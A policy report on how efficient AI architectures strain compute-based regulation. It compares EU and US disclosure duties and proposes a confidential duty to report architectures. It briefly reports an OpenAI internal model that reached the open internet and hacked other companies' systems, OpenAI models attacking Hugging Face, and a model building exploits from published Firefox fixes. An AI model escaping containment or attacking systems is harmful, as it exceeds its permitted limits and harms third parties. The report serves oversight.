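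Chip limits also affect how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model, whatever its architecture. DeepSeek's efficiency is therefore good evidence against relying on export controls to keep a specific capability from spreading, but weak evidence that the controls have no effect on the size of the lead or the scale of use.

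### Benefits for defenders

Defenders gain from efficiency too. Large developers usually reach a capability first, so they can use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Pilz and colleagues add that even when performance reaches a ceiling, large developers can run more copies than most attackers can. Cheaper models also let a hospital or a volunteer software project run checks that it couldn't otherwise afford.

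Open-weight models have particular advantages for defence. AISI notes that an organisation can run one privately, without sending data back to the developer, and adapt it to its own systems. Some safety research also requires access to a model's parameters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

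Speed matters because attackers can use a published security fix to build a working attack before users receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A defender with an equally good model could write the fix faster, but users would still be exposed until it reached them. Shortening that delay would reduce the risk whichever model the attacker used.

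The balance is probably worse for defenders in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They suggest controls on physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Those controls don't depend on how much compute the model took to train, so a more efficient architecture doesn't weaken them directly.

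## What developers must already disclose about architecture

An assessor must know that a new design exists before estimating how it shifts risk. For closed models, governments depend on what the law makes developers report. EU law requires developers to document a model's architecture. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which several leading developers have signed, developers are also asked about new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability. None of the US laws and bills covered here has an equivalent clause.

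### Technical documentation in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. As a guide, the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the better-known 10^25 threshold. Providers must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority if asked.

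Under Annex XI, the provider must document the model's architecture and number of parameters, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the computation used in training. Companies that build products on the model receive shorter documentation, which also covers the architecture and number of parameters.

With this documentation, an official could check a developer's FLOP count using the 6 × N × D rule. Working out how much computation a new design saved would be harder, because that requires a comparison with the old design, which Annex XI doesn't call for. A developer could describe a new attention mechanism in full without revealing whether it cut training compute by 5% or 80%.

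When a developer adopts a new architecture, it updates its file but doesn't have to send the update to anyone. The AI Office sees the change only if it asks. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore use a new design internally for a year without having to document it under Article 53.

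Developers of open-weight models can avoid most of this paperwork if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. For smaller open models, the public therefore gets at least some of what the AI Office would otherwise have to request. The technical reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot contain far more detail about architecture than Annex XI requires.

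A company that modifies someone else's model may have no duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes a provider only if the changes used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. When DeepSeek gave V3 a new attention mechanism, the main stage of extra training used about 6% as much compute as V3's pre-training. An outside company doing the same work would have been far below the one-third threshold, even though it had changed the model's architecture.

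### Notification under Article 52

A provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. *Are we approaching the foothills of GenAI recursive self-improvement*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, gives the deadline as two weeks. The period begins when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means the compute estimate.

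A more efficient architecture can only make this notice less likely, because it lowers the compute count. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, but it would first have to learn about the model some other way. It can also amend the threshold to reflect algorithmic improvements, as Linklaters notes.

### The model report in the Code of Practice

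The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, describes one way to comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory has to prepare a model report for the AI Office that includes a general description of the architecture and of how the model differs from the company's earlier ones.

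Measure 7.5 of the chapter goes further, covering developments that could change the overall risk from advanced models. In substance, it calls for a summary of the features of any novel architecture that materially improves on the state of the art in computational efficiency or capability. It also covers scaling laws that point to new ways of improving models, training methods that make it easier to spread a run over many sites, and signs that a safeguard has become less effective, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

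This measure is the closest thing in force to a duty to report new architectures, and a frontier developer that adopted a much better design would probably have to describe it. But the measure sets no numerical threshold for a material improvement, so the developer decides what qualifies. The developer must describe the architecture's features but doesn't have to report the size of the gain. It is also hard to judge a design against the state of the art when rivals keep their best designs secret. A developer could report a method that competitors already use, or leave out a real advance because it assumes that everyone already has it.

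The larger gap is that the measure covers only models with systemic risk, which developers normally identify by whether training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose new design cut its training compute from 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore owe no model report. This threefold gain is large enough to count as material by the standard proposed earlier, but the AI Office would not hear about it because the gain itself puts the model below the threshold. The measure works better for the largest developers, whose training runs would exceed the threshold even with a threefold saving.

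Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because the model's capabilities have changed materially. Letting users run a looped model with many more passes could change its capabilities that much. For their most capable models, signatories must update the report at least every six months. The AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets at most a summary.

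This confidential channel could matter for GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders know about its recurrent depth only from press reports. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU, Astra's model report should already describe the architecture and any loss of readability in the model's reasoning.

Other parts of the Code can also reveal facts about a model's architecture. Kodama and Chen note that evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to a model's activations, the internal numbers in which a looped model does its hidden reasoning. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. A signatory can skip independent outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, so a company whose new design raised the risk would lose that exemption. Reports of serious incidents must include an analysis of the root cause. If the architecture had contributed,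 the AI Office would learn this from the report, but only after the incident.

Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show that they comply in some other way. The Commission warns in its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, that these companies may face more requests for information, including about changes to a model over its lifetime. Such requests could cover a change of architecture, but only if the Commission asks about it. The EU began enforcing these duties in August 2026.

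### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. It was awaiting signature that summer, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the report covers the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, risk assessments, the role of third parties and the steps taken to reduce risk. The list does not include architecture, so a developer could replace its transformer with a new architecture without having to disclose the change in the report.

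A substantial modification of an existing model also requires a report. In California, large developers explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. A developer could state there that a change of architecture always counts, though the law doesn't require it to. That statement would be binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain.

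California also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to report confidentially on models they use but haven't released. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. If a new architecture made an internal model more dangerous, the developer might name it as a cause in the summary. The developer would probably not mention a cheaper way to train the same model, because it wouldn't change the risk from using that one model.

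The remaining duties have less to do with architecture. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file details about their business and ownership. SB 315 also requires independent audits, which could let an outside expert see the design, though the auditor's job is to assess compliance.

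The incident rules are narrow. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems. If the laws don't cover such an incident, regulators are unlikely to learn through them about an unannounced change in a model's layers.

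The high threshold also leaves out many efficient models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a design with an efficiency gain of 3 has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the laws count only the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used in training. If the developer has never trained anything larger, it does not have to produce a transparency report in any of the three states, though it would have to notify the European Commission before selling the model in the EU.

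### The federal reporting scheme of 2023 and 2024

The US government once planned to collect information from developers more broadly. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to survey companies building the most powerful models. Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) describes the rule the department proposed in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on any actual or planned training run that used more than 10^26 operations, and on any actual or planned computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough links between its machines.

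The timing was the most useful feature for anyone interested in new designs, because the government would have learned about a training run before it began. But the questions covered physical and digital security around training, protection of the model's parameters, and the results of tests for help with weapons or hacking. Covington & Burling's account mentions no question about architecture. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would also have been exempt, at about one-thirtieth of the reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

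### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act binds nobody unless Congress passes it, and it will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

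The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would require three regular disclosures. The first is a public transparency report, due before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model. Under Section 4(d), the report must cover the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions, any substantial modification, and the risk assessments with their results. This list closely follows the state laws and does not include architecture, parameters or training compute.

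Under the bill, a large developer would send the Commerce Department a confidential "summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks" from internal use of its frontier models, at least every three months or on another schedule the government accepts. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. As in California, the developer would include a new design in the summary only if it thought the design affected those risks.

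Large developers would also have to file a registration statement under section 4(k), giving the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. They would renew it each year, or sooner if the information changed or a frontier model changed hands. Operating a frontier model without a current statement would cost $10,000 a day.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in "how such model is deployed", such as releasing the parameters or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. A new architecture might not count. If a developer replaced the attention mechanism in a finished model and sold it under the same name at a lower price, users would get the same features, so the developer could argue that deployment hadn't changed. If the new mechanism let the model read 12 million tokens instead of one million, the longer input would look more like a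 new feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write detailed criteria, which could settle the question.

The bill's rules for outside assessors come closer to requiring disclosure of architecture. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor, who could see unredacted records and talk to staff. If "material changes to a frontier model" invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have to tell the government within seven days. A new architecture could be such a change. But the assessor would report the effect on safety, and would not have to report a design that cut training costs by two-thirds without invalidating the finding. The bill also mentions algorithmic efficiency in a clause on changing the thresholds, but that clause doesn't require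 developers to report anything.

Developers could remove trade secrets from their public reports but would still have to give the Commerce Department the complete versions. Most would probably treat an unpublished architecture as a trade secret. This arrangement would suit architectural information well, but the bill doesn't require developers to report any.

The bill would also make it harder for states to require developers to disclose architecture. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill's clause overriding state law is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. States could no longer impose new duties to disclose "the characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment of an AI model" in connection with catastrophic risk. Architecture is a characteristic of a model, so if the bill passed in this form, a state that wanted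 developers to report risky new designs would probably have to leave the matter to Congress.

### Federal bills that use capability as the trigger

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, would depend less on training compute. Moran introduced it in June 2026, and LegiScan's page for the bill (2026) lists its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Commerce Department would set "capability or other thresholds" to designate which models are covered. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain events and abilities.

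One of these is evidence that a model "when unprompted" has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research in ways that could shorten the time needed to develop more capable systems. The bill covers this evidence if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A model that devised a better architecture on its own initiative might well meet this test.

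A better architecture from human researchers would not meet the trigger, even if it had the same effect on the pace of progress. The word "unprompted" is also a problem because developers normally tell a model what to work on, and a company could argue that a model asked to search for better designs had been prompted. The trigger would then miss the most likely way for a model to discover an architecture.

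Reports under the bill would be confidential, and governments could not use them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Developers would therefore have less reason to hide a discovery. The department could still use a report to respond to a danger. It could also add reportable matters by regulation if they related to serious harm. That power might allow a rule about architectures with dangerous effects, but probably not one about efficiency alone. The maximum penalty would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

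Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act also defines the models it covers by what they can do, so an efficient design couldn't take a capable model out of scope just by using less compute. According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the bill would give the federal government mandatory access to covered models but wouldn't require government approval to release them. Testing would show what a model can do, but not necessarily how it works or how cheaply a rival could copy it. Federal testing is voluntary for now. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may offer a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before its planned release.

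### The duties compared

The Institute for Progress observes that US law requires very little public disclosure about the causes of AI progress. It says companies now share the contribution of algorithmic improvements and their own progress in effective compute voluntarily or not at all. An official would need these figures to judge whether a new architecture is material, but none of the duties in the table expressly requires them.

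| Rule and status | What the developer discloses | When and to whom | Does a new architecture trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI (in force) | Architecture, parameters, design choices, data, training compute | To the AI Office or national authorities on request | No, but the developer must update its documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Evidence that the model meets the compute condition | To the Commission within two weeks | No |
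| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Architecture, novel designs that materially improve efficiency or capability, risk assessment | To the AI Office around release, then in updates | Not by itself; release of a model with systemic risk does |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Basic model facts and risk assessments; summary of risks from internal use | To the public at release; to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | No, unless it amounts to a substantial modification |
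| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar model facts and risk assessments; ownership details | To the public at release; to a state agency | No, unless it amounts to a substantial modification |
| Illinois SB 315 (as passed by the legislature) | Similar to New York, with independent audits | To the public at release; to a state agency | No, unless it amounts to a substantial modification |
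| FRONTIER Act, transparency report (bill) | Basic model facts and risk assessments | To the public at release | Only if it changes how the model is deployed enough to need a new risk assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, internal-use summary (bill) | Summary of catastrophic risks | To the Commerce Department every three months | No |
| FRONTIER Act, registration (bill) | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | To the Commerce Department each year | No |
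| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous events and abilities, including acceleration of AI research | To the Commerce Department within seven days | No, though a model that invents one unprompted might |

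## Designing a duty to report new architectures

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers don't have to report how large a new architecture's gain is, and the Code doesn't cover gains that take a model below the compute threshold. A reporting duty written specifically for new architectures could close both gaps, but it would be justified only if the reports were useful enough.

### What governments would use the reports for

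Developers' reports could warn officials before a capability spreads. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Open-weight models then typically match a new general capability four to eight months after its release. If a developer reported a new design at the start of a three-month run, officials would have seven to eleven months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

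Politicians have asked for early warning of dangerous behaviour more than of new architectures. Representative Moran called his AI Incident Reporting Act an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the country was building the capability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The measure on novel designs in the EU's Code comes closest to applying the case for early warning to architecture.

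Reports would also provide evidence for setting compute thresholds. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ too much for a regulator to predict from them how long a threshold will keep covering a given capability. This reason for reporting has the most official support. EU law and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, both have provisions on changing thresholds that take account of algorithmic progress. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to plan for changing the numbers, and the metric if necessary. California's governor requested that report, but it gives the views of independent scholars. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that new architectures especially could make FLOP thresholds less relevant to regulators' aims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes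 that monitoring must cover more computation as efficiency improves, or cover a large amount from the start.

A new architecture can also make earlier safety tests out of date, for example by letting a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. The EU's Code and the FRONTIER Act support this reason for reporting only indirectly, since both cover material changes to a model but neither names architecture as a cause. The argument for counting architecture as a cause comes from research on looped models and models with lasting memory.

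The newest reason for a duty to report is that AI systems now do part of the research on AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. They list improvements in algorithmic efficiency among the indicators that could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls for better indicators. Benchmarks alone don't settle whether AI progress is speeding up. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If developers reported two threefold efficiency gains one year and six the next, officials would have a reason to investigate even if benchmark scores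 hadn't yet moved. Among official proposals, Moran's bill comes closest to this reasoning, because it covers models that speed up AI research unprompted.

### Public figures or confidential reports

In August 2026, IFP proposed that frontier companies voluntarily publish how fast their models are improving. Companies would break down the progress in effective compute into pre-training, post-training, algorithmic improvements, better data, distillation and scaffolding (the software built around a model). Employees would press their managers to publish, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum would help make publication normal again.

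If a company reported that its effective compute had grown 12-fold in a year, with 3× from a larger training run, 2× from data and 2× from algorithms, readers would learn a lot about the pace of progress. But the 2× from algorithms could come from a new attention design, a new optimiser or both, so the company would have to break that figure down further to isolate the effect of architecture.

IFP doesn't recommend a legal mandate for these figures. Its brief explanation is that mandates for public disclosure should focus on how companies manage risk. Its general criteria for policy suggest further reasons. It wants measures to target activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to impose little burden if the risks prove small, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Requiring companies to account publicly for every source of progress could fail all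 three criteria.

These reasons are weaker against a confidential report required only for large gains. IFP accepts that some sensitive information may be suitable only for the US government, and says that cutting-edge breakthroughs unknown to foreign companies may be less suited to publication. A secret architecture with a large gain is such a breakthrough, so the voluntary scheme would probably leave out the designs that matter most.

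*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential channel through which developers would describe the architecture, computation, data and training methods of current and upcoming runs to government alone. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports. The scheme could be voluntary or part of a law. It would tell officials the method but doesn't list the efficiency gain, which they need more to judge whether a design is material. A good duty would combine the confidential channel with IFP's request for a measured gain.

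Other proposals focus on automated research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to file confidential reports every quarter, and again within four business days of a material change in how far AI has automated their research. It would cover developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A fourfold gain found by human researchers would not trigger the extra filing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also recommends confidential reporting systems, possibly using industry-wide totals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) groups the information developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.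 It has no separate category for new architectures, though a new architecture could affect all four.

### Objections and replies

Developers will worry that reporting could reveal their methods to rivals. Under Kolt and colleagues' approach, information about architecture never goes to other developers. Moran's bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how a statute could protect the information inside government. Reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and filing one would not waive trade-secret protection. Leaving the method out of the report would be safer still. Even then, other laboratories would know where to look if they learned that a rival had found a fourfold gain in attention, so developers should have to report the effects of a change but not which component changed.

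A central file of the best designs would also attract spies. IFP expects research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as AI takes over more of the research. If developers keep the methods to themselves, a thief could steal only a list of gains and plans from the agency. The agency would still have to guard that list closely, because it would show which companies were worth attacking.

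Vague triggers are a harder problem. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements should probably be quite specific, and a word like "material" is not specific. A numerical gain is a clearer trigger, but people can interpret even a carefully defined measure differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration in terms of effective compute, and some participants still seem to have understood it differently. The rule therefore has to specify the text, the tuning and the baseline for the comparison.

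A developer could also avoid a numerical trigger by not measuring the gain. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may similarly deter some developers from testing rigorously. A second trigger can remove the advantage of not measuring by requiring a report before any large run on a changed architecture that the developer hasn't compared with the old one.

Reporting should be a small burden for large developers. Comparing a new design trained with 10^23 FLOP to an old one that needs 4 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the same loss takes about 350,000 H100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, or $700,000 at $2 an hour. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost 200 times as much, and few developers would start one without first testing the design. A spending threshold like ARI's would spare small companies, but it would also miss a small company with a secret and much more efficient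 design, which other rules are least likely to catch. Requiring a short form from every developer that uses more than a modest amount of compute is the better compromise.

Officials may not be able to judge the reports they receive. Kolt and colleagues list institutional capacity among the main challenges and say that building it will take significant time and talent. IFP recommends giving CAISI, the US government's testing centre, a staff of 184 and a budget of at least $84 million a year. Outsiders can already check some claims without a developer's help. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page found that the wait before a model starts to answer grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost linearly for two Claude 5 models. Such tests can't confirm a saving in training compute, so an agency would gain little from developers' reports without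 staff who can interpret scaling curves.

### Drafting the rule

The main trigger for a report could be an efficiency gain of at least 3× over the last design the developer reported, measured at 10^22 FLOP or more. This is the threshold for a material gain proposed earlier, and comparing with the last reported design means that small improvements count once they add up. Some designs should require a report whatever their efficiency, such as those that carry hidden reasoning from one token to the next or keep changing their parameters after release. Published designs should not be exempt, because developers could then avoid reporting a design by publishing it, which would spread it. A report on a published design could simply cite the paper.

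Kolt and colleagues leave open when developers should report. Reporting at discovery gives the most warning, but discovery is hard to date and many promising designs fail at larger scale. Reporting at release could come months after the developer started using the model internally. The best time is the start of a large training run, because computer records show the date and the developer has just committed money to the design. The report could be due before the developer first uses the design in a training run above 10^24 FLOP, publishes it, or releases a model that uses it, whichever comes first.

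Developers should also have to update the report when the run ends, much as Moran's bill would require supplemental reports. Thirty days would be soon enough for this update, since deadlines measured in hours suit emergencies. For example, the FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

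Reports should go to a single agency. Kolt and colleagues would judge it on its information security, technical competence, independence, and legal power and resources to act. In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious choice because it already receives model reports. In the United States, the Commerce Department could receive the reports and have CAISI, which is part of the department, assess them.

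Moran's bill would stop governments from using a developer's reports to regulate it, which is more protection than this duty should give. An official who learns of a large efficiency gain may need to ask the developer for new tests before any specific danger appears. ARI's model is better because findings can lead to stricter reporting and inform later standards, though no developer is penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. ARI would also have the government publish aggregate reports. With only a handful of developers, readers could easily guess which one had made a large gain, so the government should publish ranges, and only after a delay.

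To check a report, an examiner could read the training records at the developer's offices and repeat the smallest test there. ARI would have developers keep internal records and give examiners secure access to them. The developer could also submit a cryptographic hash of its technical description. This is a short code calculated from the document, and it would no longer match if anyone later changed the document. Whistleblower protections, which ARI and Bommasani and colleagues both support, would help uncover designs that a developer never reported.

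Penalties needn't be enormous. A developer keeps the savings from a new design whether or not it reports the design, so the penalty only has to outweigh the cost of filing and the risk of a leak. At the maximum rate in Moran's bill, failing to report for a month could cost a developer $60 million. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith. That distinction matters because an honest forecast of a fourfold gain can easily turn out to be wrong.

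### A sample report

Suppose an invented company has found a design with a fourfold gain at 10^23 FLOP and plans to use it for a much larger model. Its report might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | New calculations within the layers; description kept at the company, hash filed |
| Baseline | The company's current mixture of experts, with the same text and equal tuning |
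| Measured gain | 2.8× at 10^21 FLOP, 3.3× at 10^22 and 4.0× at 10^23, counted in the new design's compute |
| Uncertainty | 3.2× to 5.0× at 10^23 FLOP, from repeated runs |
| Generality | About 4× on mathematics and code, 2× on factual recall |
| Planned use | One run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP; access through a paid service; parameters not released |
| Running the model | Same computation and memory per token as the baseline |
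| Oversight | Reasoning remains in text; parameters fixed after training |
| Origin | Proposed by staff; AI agents ran most of the tests |

The regulator can use the measured gain to estimate how far ahead the company may be. If ordinary progress is 3× a year, a fourfold gain equals about 15 months of progress. The planned run would use less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company wouldn't have to notify the Commission under Article 52. But the fourfold gain would bring the run's effective compute to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

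How much to trust that figure depends on the scale of the tests. The planned run is 60 times as large as the largest test, and in the tests the gain grew by a factor of 1.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. If that continued, the gain would reach 5.5×. For a cautious range, the regulator can assume that the gain shrinks at that rate from the low end of the uncertainty or grows at that rate from the high end, which gives 2.3× to 6.9×. If the company had measured the same 4× at only 10^20 FLOP, the same calculation would give 1.3× to 12×, and the regulator would do better to ask for a larger test first.

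At the low end of the narrower range, the model's effective compute would still be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator can therefore ask the company to test it for the dangers expected of a model above the threshold, even though its actual FLOP count is below it. The entry on generality suggests starting with abilities that depend on mathematics and code, such as hacking.

The planned use indicates how quickly the risk could spread. Because the company will keep the parameters private, outsiders can't run the model without the company monitoring them. The design also doesn't change the cost of running a model of a given size, so it wouldn't by itself let an attacker run more copies. If the company decided to release the parameters, it would have to update its report first, and the regulator would reassess the risk.

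Nobody could build the model from this report, because it doesn't describe the new calculations. It also can't show whether a second company with a similar gain has found the same method, which would suggest that others will find it soon. An examiner would have to read both companies' technical descriptions at their offices to find out.

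## Adjusting compute thresholds as efficiency improves

The company in the sample report could train a model below the EU's threshold that performs like one well above it. A reporting duty would let the regulator find out about the model, but the legal duties to assess and reduce its risks would still depend on a fixed number of FLOP. Any fixed number goes out of date because better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and bigger budgets push unremarkable models over the threshold.

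### Two opposite drifts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. By the formula used earlier for smaller actors, the requirement will fall to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or in 1.3 years at 6×. After that, a developer could build the capability without crossing the EU's threshold. The 10^26 thresholds in California and New York would stop covering it as soon as methods improved at all. A new architecture with a 7× gain, about what Ant Group measured for its mixture of experts, would cut the requirement to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at once, and progress at 3× a year would lower it to 10^25 FLOP in another four months.

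Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10^26, with more added each year than the year before. Many of these models won't be near the frontier. Grok 4, released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the EU's threshold.

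These two trends call for opposite corrections. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering the same capability. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4× a year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 over the same period to stay equally far below them. These figures differ by a factor of 144, so legislators have to decide whether the threshold should follow a level of danger or the largest training runs.

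Regulators have reasons to lower a compute threshold more slowly than efficiency improves. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the rate of efficiency improvement is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may also get better at coping with a given capability. A lower threshold also covers start-ups and academics, who find it harder to comply, and gives officials more models to oversee. The argument about coping is stronger for hacking than for biology, given the balance between attackers and defenders described earlier.

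### Who can move the thresholds

In the EU, the Commission itself can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks.

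The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level isn't fixed and that the Commission expects it to change. This suggests that the threshold should rise as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler also think the Act's reference to hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP but doesn't change what such a model can do.

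The Commission has been slow to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25.

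Until the threshold changes, a provider whose model exceeds it but is far behind the frontier can ask the Commission to release it from the extra duties. The provider must show, for example with benchmark results, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises including details of the architecture. The provider can't use safeguards as grounds for release, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. This process works for a few models a year, but if providers made requests for half of the 165 models in the forecast, officials would have more than 80 to judge.

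Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department "increase", but not lower, the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending amounts that define large developers. The department would have to set them at the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of algorithmic and hardware efficiency. It would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish its reasons, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

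The bill lets the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it, which contradicts the bill's own criteria. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at one review takes 1.1 × 10^25 at the next, two years later. The official could conclude that efficiency had put a catastrophic capability far below the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Sponsors may want to assure smaller developers that officials won't extend the rules to them, but the bill could do that by limiting how far and how often officials may lower the threshold.

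California's legislature kept the power to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. As of 7 August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports showed no report filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

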